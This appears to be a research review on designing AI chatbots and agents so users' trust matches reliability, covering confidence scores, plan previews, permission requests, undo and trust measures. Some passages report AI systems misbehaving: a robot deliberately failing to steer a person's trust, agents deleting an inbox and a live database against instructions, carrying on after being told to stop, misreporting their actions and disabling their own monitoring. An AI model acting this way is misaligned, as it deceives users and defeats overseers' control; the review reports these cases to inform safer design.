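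Adapting also means that two people with the same question may get different information. A good reason to doubt a diagnosis could help a doctor with moderate trust as much as one with high trust. Showing everything to everyone also has drawbacks, as the constant explanations showed. A reasonable compromise is to keep all the information one click away for everyone and adapt only what appears first. The explanations also need careful wording. The researchers had GPT-4o write a convincing case for each diagnosis, even for diagnoses the model would not have rated correct. A product that did the same would give users one-sided arguments presented as explanations.

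The most serious objection to these systems is that they can steer people without their knowledge. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the robot was 90% likely to break the glass. It first reached for the can to see whether the person would step in. If the person didn't, the robot inferred that trust was too high and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would take over when it reached for the glass. This improved the team's average score, but it gave the person false evidence about how well the robot handled bottles. The researchers chose this method partly because their robot couldn't speak, but a chatbot can tell the freelancer that it often gets foreign income wrong.

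Srinivasan and Thomason encourage developers to tell users that the assistant is modelling their trust. A useful test is whether an intervention would still work if the user knew about it. A pause would still work, because people can think during it even if they know why it appeared. The deliberate failures and the untrue "thinking" message depend on users not knowing.

A company could also use the same loop to increase trust instead of calibrating it. Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that maximised trust. It reached for the fragile glass first, partly because people trusted it least at the start and were more likely to step in before they could see it fail.

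## Trust features for AI agents

The features covered so far help a user decide whether to accept an answer. An AI agent carries out a task, using tools to edit files, send messages or spend money, so a mistake can take effect before the user sees it. Suppose the freelancer hands her tax return to an agent instead of asking a chatbot about it. The agent collects her invoices, fills in a spreadsheet, emails two clients about missing receipts and files the return.

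*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a paper on students using a general-purpose agent, points out that users must also judge whether the agent should have acted. For example, a freelancer might be horrified that an agent emailed a client, even if every figure in the email was right.

Older research offers little guidance here. Wischnewski and colleagues found that studies of delegation mostly concerned self-driving vehicles. They also note that cooperation can turn into delegation when users become passive. For example, a user who approves every step without reading it has delegated the whole job.

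### How errors add up

If a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

So an agent that almost never makes a mistake on a single step still spoils nearly one run in five.

| Reliability of each step | All 20 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
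| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

In practice, an agent's steps aren't independent. If the agent reads a foreign invoice in the wrong currency at step 3, every later total will be wrong too. But agents can also notice and fix their own mistakes. If this one fixed half of its mistakes, each step would in effect be 99.5% reliable, and about 90% of runs would succeed.

If a user can only accept or reject an agent's whole run, and one step in 20 is wrong, they must either let the error through or throw away 19 good steps. Much of what a product can do for trust in an agent is to split the run into parts that the user can judge separately.

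### Setting the scope

Before the agent starts, the user can limit which files, accounts and actions it may use. These limits cap the damage a bad run can do, so the user needs to trust the agent less, though they aren't evidence that the agent is good at the task.

A limit on an agent works only if software enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's real inbox even though she had told it to "confirm before acting". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A model can fail to follow a plain-language instruction, so a user who thinks the instruction is an enforced limit will trust the agent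 too much.

An enforced limit can still permit things the user never wanted. The freelancer may let the agent send email to ask for two receipts, but that permission also lets it email all her clients. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, therefore recommend that products distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. People were fairly comfortable with narrow, low-risk access, but were stricter about sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task.

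Rehearsing an agent's work can show users what limits to set on it. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning tool that simulates replies from the people an agent would contact, so users can refine the agent's rules before it writes to real people. This gives new users a track record to judge, though only for the situations that the simulation includes. The main laboratory test had ten participants.

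### Previewing the plan

A plan preview lists the steps the agent intends to take, and often lets the user change them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the most detailed test. It had 248 people supervise a simulated assistant on six everyday tasks. Some could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action as it came up, some could do both, and some could do neither. The table shows results for the 63 people who could do neither. "Trusted the plan" means they answered yes when asked whether carrying it out would give a correct result.

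| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted the flawed plans 86% of the time and the correct ones 87% of the time, so they barely told them apart. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled them. The last column shows that the plans were also a poor guide to the outcome. The credit card plan had faults but usually worked, while the Japan plan was fine but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. A preview gives the user evidence of what the agent intends to do, but little evidence of how well it will do it.

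Letting users edit an agent's plan or check each of its actions helped on some tasks and hurt on others. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. Editing the plan raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. On the three tasks whose plans were already correct, editing made the plans slightly worse on average. Checking each action raised success on the Japan trip task from about 5% to about 22%, because users could replace the bad itinerary. Across all six tasks, neither kind of control made trust better calibrated or significantly improved the results, and both added to users' mental load.

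The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that is now very old, and a current agent would probably handle two transactions in one step. Better models will write fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws may be harder to spot. A preview is most useful when it shows facts that only the user can check. The freelancer can't check "Step 4: reconcile income", but if she has just fallen out with Mr Shah, she will immediately see the problem with "Email Mr Shah about the March receipt".

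### Asking permission

A permission request shows the user one action and waits for a yes or no. In principle, the request is better evidence than a plan because the action is specific and hasn't happened yet. According to Salerno and colleagues, practitioners base their decision on the action's risk and scope, whether it fits the task, how well they know the agent, and where the agent is running.

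Approval requests often don't give users enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them and uninformative requests in 31. Requests tended to show the command but not its effect. If a request shows only that the agent wants to run a setup script, a user who approves it is approving whatever code the script contains. A request such as "Delete 14 files from Receipts and change 3" would let users judge the action without knowing how to program.

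The other common failure is making too many requests, which leads to the habituation described earlier. Some people in those reports had turned requests off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

Yan found that standing rules gave less protection. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of them outside what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set rules beforehand ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

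The rules cut approval requests from 18 to about 11 per person. But roughly 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in that group, compared with about 40% when people had to approve each action and 46% with automated review (calculated from the reported counts and differences). People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran.

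The groups differed in several ways, so it is unclear why people who wrote rules then approved more. They may have assumed that anything reaching them had already passed some check. Some may also have liked the extra help, and if so, it is a little harsh to count their approval as a failure of protection. Either way, 40% is a worrying result for the design that asks about everything.

Automated review is meant to interrupt users only for doubtful actions. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its reviewing model blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats using automated review lead to an interruption. A blocked agent gets an explanation and can often find a safer way to proceed without involving the user. These are Cursor's own figures, and they don't measure how often the reviewer is right. The programmer Simon Willison discussed a similar feature in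 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an August 2026 blog post. He accepts that it is better than constantly asking users for approval, but points out that it would still have missed 11% of the harmful actions in a test.

When a product asks for confirmation, the timing matters. Salerno and colleagues cite research by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming once at the end. If an agent misreads a currency at step 3 of a 20-step task, a check after step 10 catches the error after seven more steps, while a check at the end catches it after 17. Salerno and colleagues also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. They recommend separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out an approach. If the freelancer rejects one email, the product should let her say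 whether she dislikes the wording or doesn't want the agent to contact clients at all.

### Reporting progress

An agent gives progress reports so that the user knows what it is doing and what it has finished. Too few reports leave the user unsure what is happening, and too many are as tiring as doing the work. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in car assistants that carry out multi-step tasks while the user also has to watch the road.

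Agents have sometimes given false accounts of their own actions, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An independent record is therefore better evidence than an agent's self-report. In the freelancer's case, the agent's statement "I've emailed both clients" is a self-report, while the copies in her sent folder are a record. A progress screen can tick off each email once it appears in the sent folder, and mark any step without such a record as unconfirmed.

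### Interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides field data on how oversight changes with experience, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

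Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but some of the extra interruptions may be corrections that users previously made by refusing an action at the approval prompt. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to stay. And the figures don't show whether users interrupted the turns that were going wrong, so a team can't use them to tell whether users are supervising attentively or interrupting needlessly.

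Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped by itself, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users can learn from these questions where the agent is unsure. A lack of questions is much weaker evidence that the work is going well, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

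An interrupt button helps only if someone is watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Stopping can also leave a task half done, with one client emailed and the other not, so the software should list what the agent has completed. The button has to cut off the agent's access to its tools, because an agent can carry on after its user tells it to stop, as happened in the inbox incident.

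### Reviewing the changes

After the run, the user can inspect what changed, for example in a list of edited cells with the old and new values side by side. This gives more direct evidence about the run than the other features because it shows what the agent did instead of what it planned to do, but it comes when the user most wants to be finished.

Salerno and colleagues cite two studies of how programmers review AI's work. In one, proposed code changes written with AI help went through faster than those written by humans alone, with fewer comments and reviews. The AI-assisted changes might have been simpler, so this doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless. In the other, an eye-tracking study, programmers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. What they did also differed from what they said they intended to do.

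A complete list of changes can also omit things the user needs to know. It shows the 60 cells the agent filled in, but not the invoice the agent never found or the private files it read. A good review screen for the freelancer would put the doubtful items first and include an overall check, such as comparing her total income with the deposits in her bank account.

### Undoing

Undo, like a scope limit, reduces the harm from an agent's errors, so a user can reasonably delegate more to a mediocre agent when every change is reversible. It doesn't help the user judge how reliable the agent is. Undo fails when nobody notices the error in time, or when the change has already had effects elsewhere, such as when someone has sent an email quoting the altered spreadsheet.

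From a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, Anthropic estimates that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup>), but they probably cluster in certain kinds of work. The estimate relies on Anthropic's model Claude, which classified each action in isolation, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo.

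Given the low figure, a product could limit permission requests to about eight per 1,000 actions by asking only before irreversible ones, few enough for people to read each request. It could also postpone those actions. If the agent saves its emails as drafts and prepares the tax return without filing it, the freelancer can review both and make one decision before anything becomes irreversible. Salerno and colleagues also recommend making it clearer which actions can be reversed.

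### Evidence from repeated runs

All of these features apply after the user has decided to start a run. To decide how much to hand over, she needs to know how the agent is likely to perform, and its stated confidence is an uncertain guide. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, and asked each agent after every task how confident it was. Average confidence matched the success rate more closely in recent models than in older ones, but the confidence scores didn't consistently get better at separating successes from failures. They generally did on the customer-service tasks, but on the general tasks there was no clear improvement, and some of the newest models did worse.

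The researchers also ran every task five times to see whether an agent that succeeded once would succeed again. Their measure of outcome consistency is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂<sub>t</sub>* is the share of runs in which the agent completes task *t*. Imagine two agents that both succeed 80% of the time over ten tasks. One always completes the same eight and always fails the other two, so *C* is 1. The other completes every task in four runs out of five, so *C* is 0.36. The freelancer can learn to keep two jobs away from the first agent. With the second, any job might fail on any day, and her past experience won't tell her when.

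Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many agents also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. A user who has watched an agent succeed once will therefore probably overestimate how reliably it will succeed again.

Measured consistency has an advantage over stated confidence because it records what the agent did, and anyone can check it by running the tasks again. It should be reported with a success rate, since an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. Measuring it also takes more than a handful of runs, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time will pass five runs in a row about a third of the time. A team could tell the freelancer, "In 50 trial runs on returns like yours, the agent got the total right 46 times." Rabanser and colleagues measured agents,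 not their users, so their results don't show whether people who saw such a figure would delegate more sensibly. They argue that the standard should rise with autonomy, because an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful when someone checks its work but unacceptable when nobody does.

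## How the features combine

Most of the experiments described so far changed one feature at a time, but a product usually shows several at once. The freelancer's chatbot might show a confidence score, an explanation and two source links on one screen, use a friendly tone, and make her wait before she can copy the figure. Their combined effect can differ from what the separate experiments suggest. One feature may depend on another, such as a warning that appears only when the confidence score is low. Another may add text that makes a more useful cue easier to miss. And a feature that helps on one task, or for one kind of user, may do harm elsewhere.

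### Features that need each other

How useful a low-confidence warning is depends on how well the chatbot's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose the chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and shows a warning whenever its confidence is below 80%. If the warning appears on 14 wrong answers and 10 right ones, 76 answers carry no warning, and 6 of those (about 8%) are wrong. If the chatbot is overconfident, the warning might appear on only 3 wrong answers and 5 right ones. Then 92 answers carry no warning, and 17 of those (about 18%) are wrong. A user who accepts every answer without a warning would accept 17 errors instead of 6, although the chatbot is right just as often.

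Explanations can depend on confidence in the same way. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a design that explains alternative answers when the AI's confidence is low, and only the top answer when it is high. If the model is overconfident, this design would justify wrong answers without explaining the alternatives. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that simple confidence thresholds are enough only under restrictive conditions.

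Confidence scores in turn need feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, people worked with AIs whose confidence was too high, too low or reversed, so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. They improved with practice in every condition. The freelancer gets too little feedback to make that adjustment, and a threshold in the software stays the same until the team changes it.

A confidence display can lose its effect on trust once people learn whether the answer was right. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people in the US a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount. After people learned whether the answer was right, the type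 of indicator no longer had a significant effect on their trust. Displays therefore probably matter most in products whose users seldom get feedback.

The quality of an explanation may also affect how people use a confidence score. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether teams switched answers, but this depended considerably on the quality of the explanation. Designers who improve confidence scores but leave poor explanations beside them may see little benefit.

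### Features that weaken each other

Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw more of a model's workings became worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes. The participants may have been overloaded with information, or they may have examined the model's reasoning instead of the case in front of them. A team could address the first problem by showing less on the screen, and the second by putting the unusual facts of the case first.

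A feature can also replace a better check, as when the argument diagram described earlier led people to open fewer sources. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes cues that make checking easier from cues that make an answer look more authoritative. Source links can do either, depending on whether people open them.

Adding more of a useful feature doesn't reliably help. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, found no clear benefit from asking two questions about a plan instead of one. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions from the AI significantly improved how well people's reliance on it matched its correctness. Participants appreciated comparison information, but it did not necessarily improve their reliance.

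### The used-car experiment

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues tested two features separately and together in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a preregistered experiment from November 2026. They studied multi-modal AI, which combines different kinds of input, such as photographs and text. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw the photographs, the specifications and overall advice from GPT-5.1. Three car experts had set the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time.

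One group of 60 saw only the model's overall advice. A second group also saw its advice based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. A third saw the overall advice with a short explanation, and the fourth saw all three pieces of advice, each with an explanation. Nobody learned the right answers during the task.

The researchers measured appropriate reliance as the share of final decisions that were correct. With two options, people decide correctly by following correct advice or rejecting wrong advice. The two middle columns below come from the paper's counts.

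| Shown | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| Advice per modality as well | 72.1% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Explanation as well | 71.8% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| Both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

With both features, people were right 5.1 points more often than with the overall advice alone, but they followed more wrong advice as well as more right advice. The gap between these two rates, a simple measure of discrimination, was similar with overall advice alone (11.5 points) and with both features (12.8 points). Mishra and colleagues conclude that the conditions differed in how often people followed the AI, not in how well they told right advice from wrong. Someone who accepted all the advice would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the four groups.

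The evidence for each feature alone is weaker. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by about 3 points on average, which was just significant in the planned one-sided test. The separate verdicts raised it by about 2 points, which was not significant. The experiment also found no significant sign that the features strengthened each other, although an experiment of this size could easily have missed a modest effect.

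Showing people the separate verdicts changed their behaviour when the verdicts agreed, but made almost no difference when they conflicted. When the verdicts agreed, showing them led people to follow right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) but reject wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). The researchers had made the AI equally accurate in both cases, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. All the verdicts came from the same model, so they could share the same mistakes, but people may have taken them for independent opinions.

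Outside the experiment, agreement might well predict accuracy, and it would then be sensible for users to follow the AI more when its verdicts agree. A team can find out by comparing the AI's accuracy when its verdicts agree with its accuracy when they conflict. If conflict predicts errors, Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the verdicts only when they conflict and telling users what the conflict means for reliability, but they haven't tested either idea.

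### Why the gain can vanish

Adding both features raised the share of right advice that people followed by 9.6 points and the share of wrong advice by 8.3 points. If those changes stayed the same for an AI with accuracy *a*, the gain in right decisions would be

$$0.096\,a - 0.083\,(1-a)$$

| AI's accuracy | Right decisions, overall advice | Right decisions, both features | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
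| 90% | 65.4% | 73.2% | +7.8 points |
| 75% | 61.8% | 66.9% | +5.1 points |
| 60% | 58.2% | 60.6% | +2.4 points |
| 40% | 53.4% | 52.2% | −1.2 points |

The gain reaches zero when the AI is right about 47% of the time, which is worse than chance on a two-option question. Few teams would knowingly release a system that inaccurate, but a system with good average accuracy can still do badly on one category of cases. An invoice reader that is right 95% of the time on domestic invoices could be right only 40% on a rare foreign format, and the same screen would then do harm on those invoices.

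The threshold can be much higher for people who are already good at telling right advice from wrong. A car dealer, for example, might follow 95% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice. If the extra features raised those figures to 97% and 28%, the dealer would gain only when the AI was right more than 80% of the time. With the 75% accurate AI from the experiment, the dealer would do slightly worse.

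Whether the features help also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Per 100 decisions at 75% accuracy, the two features led people to follow about 7.2 more pieces of right advice and 2.1 more pieces of wrong advice. If following wrong advice is more than about 3.5 times as bad as rejecting right advice, the features do net harm even though accuracy rises.

### Different support for different tasks

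An April 2026 study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared similar kinds of support on two tasks. One used RAVEN matrices, visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern. The other used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

In the first experiment, described earlier, seeing the AI's answer raised 27 students' accuracy on the visual puzzles from 37.0% to 49.8%. The second experiment gave 100 students ten hard puzzles each. One group worked alone, and the others saw the AI's answer by itself, with a written explanation, with a heatmap of the image areas that had influenced it, or with probabilities for all the options. In the third experiment, 80 students answered ten LSAT questions each, and explanations written by experts replaced the heatmap. In the second and third experiments, each group had 20 students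 and the AI was right on six of the ten items.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
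| LSAT | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

(The 57.0% can be calculated from the other two figures in its row.) On the LSAT questions, the model's explanations were clearly best. They helped people use the AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones, and raised their accuracy above the AI's own 60%. People still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. On the visual puzzles, people were right 24.6% of the time alone and 53.5% to 60.5% of the time with help, but there was no significant difference among the four kinds of help.

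The experiments therefore found a clearly best form of support for one task but not for the other, so they don't show that each task has its own best support. The tasks also used different models. ChatGPT-5 supplied the LSAT answers and explanations, while the puzzle answers came from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a specialised vision network. Written explanations may suit verbal questions better than visual ones, or ChatGPT-5's explanations may have been better.

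The two tasks show how much a confidence trigger depends on the model behind it. For the visual puzzles, the researchers tested a rule after the fact, in which software would accept the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart and otherwise keep the person's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw those probabilities. Because this calculation used the same responses, the rule needs a fresh test. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so the same rule would have accepted many of them and a low-confidence warning would not have appeared.

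### Reliability and difficulty

The used-car calculation shows that raising acceptance helps more when the system is reliable. But *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that serious failures in a reliable system may be too rare to correct people's growing reliance. The effect of explanations can also depend on how well the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. When Srinivasan and Thomason gave supporting explanations to users with low trust, under-reliance fell most clearly when the AI's confidence was miscalibrated.

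People tend to rely on AI more when tasks are harder, especially if they have little expertise, according to the research that Raees and Papangelis review. In simulations from *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), over-reliance rose from about 2% on easy tasks to 38% on hard ones with a poor AI, and to 16% with a good AI. The simulations involved no people, so these figures illustrate a theory and are weak evidence of how large the effect is in practice.

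A "difficult" case can be hard to solve or hard to check, and the effect of explanations depends on which. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites a 2024 paper in which explanations that pointed to features of the case reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. The largest mazes in the earlier experiments, where a highlighted path helped most, were hard to solve but easy to check. Before adding explanations for hard cases, a team should measure how long users take to check one of those cases.

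### Expertise

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, novices accepted more of the AI's suggestions, both right and wrong, while experienced tutors sometimes rejected right ones. Such a difference in overall reliance doesn't mean that a particular feature will affect the two groups differently. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of investment advice, the AI swayed less expert participants more easily, but neither of the two personalisation features tested had a reliably different effect on them than on more expert participants.

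In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) did find such a feature in abstention, which means that the AI sometimes withholds its advice. In their experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One group got advice every time. The other group first read that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial, and twice saw "No advice available". Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

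| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves most expert (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention affected the two groups significantly differently, but the drop among everyone else was not significant by itself. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people tire of weighing advice against their own judgement, so they are more open to advice when they get less of it. Alternatively, experts may have become less receptive because they were needlessly contradicted. Where one AI abstained, the other recommended a particular good option even to people who had already chosen an equally good one. Because every question had two good options, switching also wasn't always an improvement.

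These "experts" had only rated themselves as experts. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject good AI advice. A self-rating may therefore be a better predictor of how someone will treat advice than of how good their own answers are.

People's thinking habits also matter. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment in which three cognitive forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

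### Workload and stakes

Time pressure usually increases reliance, and *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as evidence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a measure of how far people moved towards an AI's advice on pathology images rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. The time limit in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments was a partial exception, perhaps because people already followed most of the AI's wrong answers when they had no limit. A team that tests a feature only on unhurried volunteers may overestimate how much it will prompt people to check the AI's answers at work.

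In Johnson's (2025) *Raising the Stakes*, people facing higher stakes took longer, accepted more wrong advice from an AI and were no more accurate overall. The 52 participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, with help from an AI that was right on 28 of 40 images. One group read that the disease was mild and could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other read that it was life-threatening and could earn £4.50, but had to be more accurate to keep it. Johnson suggests that people who couldn't confirm their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure. The study was small, and both groups rated the task as equally important, so it isn't clear what caused the difference.

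Payment made people more careful in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but they also received immediate feedback and could solve the puzzles by thinking harder. Thinking harder was less useful in the second film-question experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues. There, stakes reduced the AI's boost to people's confidence from 46 points to 36, but did not significantly change its effect on accuracy or on how often people declined to answer. A reminder that an answer matters is therefore more likely to work when it comes with a way to check the answer, such as the tax authority's page beside the freelancer's figure.

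### Finding problems between features

Ten features that can each be on or off make 1,024 different screens, far too many to test. A team can start with pairs in which one feature uses the other's output, or in which both need the user's attention in the same few seconds. Testing with neither feature, with each one alone, and with both shows whether one feature changes the effect of the other. Several of the tests below use seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in a test to see whether users catch them.

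| Feature | What it depends on | What it can undermine | Test that would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Lower scores on wrong answers | Checking of high-scoring answers | Compare the scores of right and wrong answers on each kind of task |
| Low-confidence warning | A model that doubts its own mistakes | Caution when no warning appears | Count the wrong answers that trigger no warning |
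| Explanation | A quick way to check it | Use of source links | Count seeded errors caught and links opened, with and without it |
| Source link | Users who open it and a page that settles the question | Doubt, if the link alone reassures people | Link seeded errors to pages that contradict them |
| Separate verdicts | Agreement that predicts accuracy | Rejection of wrong advice | Compare the AI's accuracy when verdicts agree and when they conflict |
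| Friendly tone | A model that stays accurate when warm | Hedges and warnings | Show the same warning on warm and neutral versions of seeded errors |
| Pause or question | Users who can find the mistake | Attention to later prompts | Compare errors caught in the first week and after a month |
| Accuracy figure | Recent results for the same kind of task | Attention to the individual answer | Compare the figure with accuracy on rare kinds of task |
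| Withheld advice | A sound rule for when to withhold | Less confident users' acceptance of later advice | Compare acceptance of right and wrong advice by level of expertise |
| Adaptive feature | A good estimate of the user's trust | Trust in explanations, if some mislead | Compare it with the same feature shown always and at random |
| Agent's permission request | A clear description of the action's effect | Careful reading of later requests | Place a harmless but unrequested action late in a long session |

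## Measuring whether trust is calibrated

The tests at the end of the previous section compare versions of a product, so they require a measure of how well people's trust fits the system. Questionnaires record how much people say they trust it, while behavioural measures track what they do with its right and wrong outputs.

### Trust questionnaires

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. Jian, Bisantz and Drury designed the most popular one in 2000 for automation in general. People rate its 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust, so many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12.

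To test this questionnaire on AI, Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people in the US two videos each, one of an AI working well and one of an AI failing. In the failures, a self-driving car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and a chatbot said that 50 was bigger than 5,000. A single trust score fitted the ratings poorly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, though still not well on some standard measures of fit. The correlation between the two scores was −0.70.

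Suppose one user rates every trust and distrust statement 6 out of 7 because the chatbot is brilliant on most questions and alarming on a few. Another user has no strong opinion and rates every statement 4. When the distrust ratings are reversed to calculate a single average, the first user's 6s become 2s. The two users' averages are then 4.3 and 4.0, almost the same even though their views are very different. This is a good reason to report the trust and distrust scores separately.

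Trust scores were much higher for the systems that worked, so the questionnaire responds to reliability. But the failures were blatant, and people watched the systems instead of using them. The experiment doesn't show whether the questionnaire would register a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80%.

Newer scales are more specific. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) uses an 11-item scale from 2023 by Choung and colleagues that separates "human-like trust" (good intentions and integrity) from "functionality trust" (competence). With this scale, a team could find that a friendlier tone has made its chatbot seem better intentioned but no more competent. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) introduces a scale for chatbots that give emotional support, and this scale also covers perceived bias. The paper cites a review in which more than half of the questionnaires came with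 no evidence of validity.

Even a good questionnaire can mismeasure trust if the study is badly designed. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviewed 83 papers and found that experiments often left out part of what defines trust, such as having something to lose. When participants have nothing at stake, their ratings may only reflect how much they liked the AI.

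### What stated trust leaves out

There is no natural way to convert a trust score into reliability, so nobody can say whether 5.2 out of 7 is too high for a chatbot that is right 85% of the time. A team can instead ask users, "Out of 100 answers like these, how many do you think are right?" and compare their estimates with the chatbot's actual accuracy. But a user who correctly says 85 may still be unable to tell which answers are wrong.

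Reliance can also change while stated trust stays the same. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice, half of which was wrong. For one group, the screen highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. When people's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, 38.9% switched with the highlighting, compared with 29.6% without it. Average trust was about 4.4 out of 7 in both groups, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the difference.

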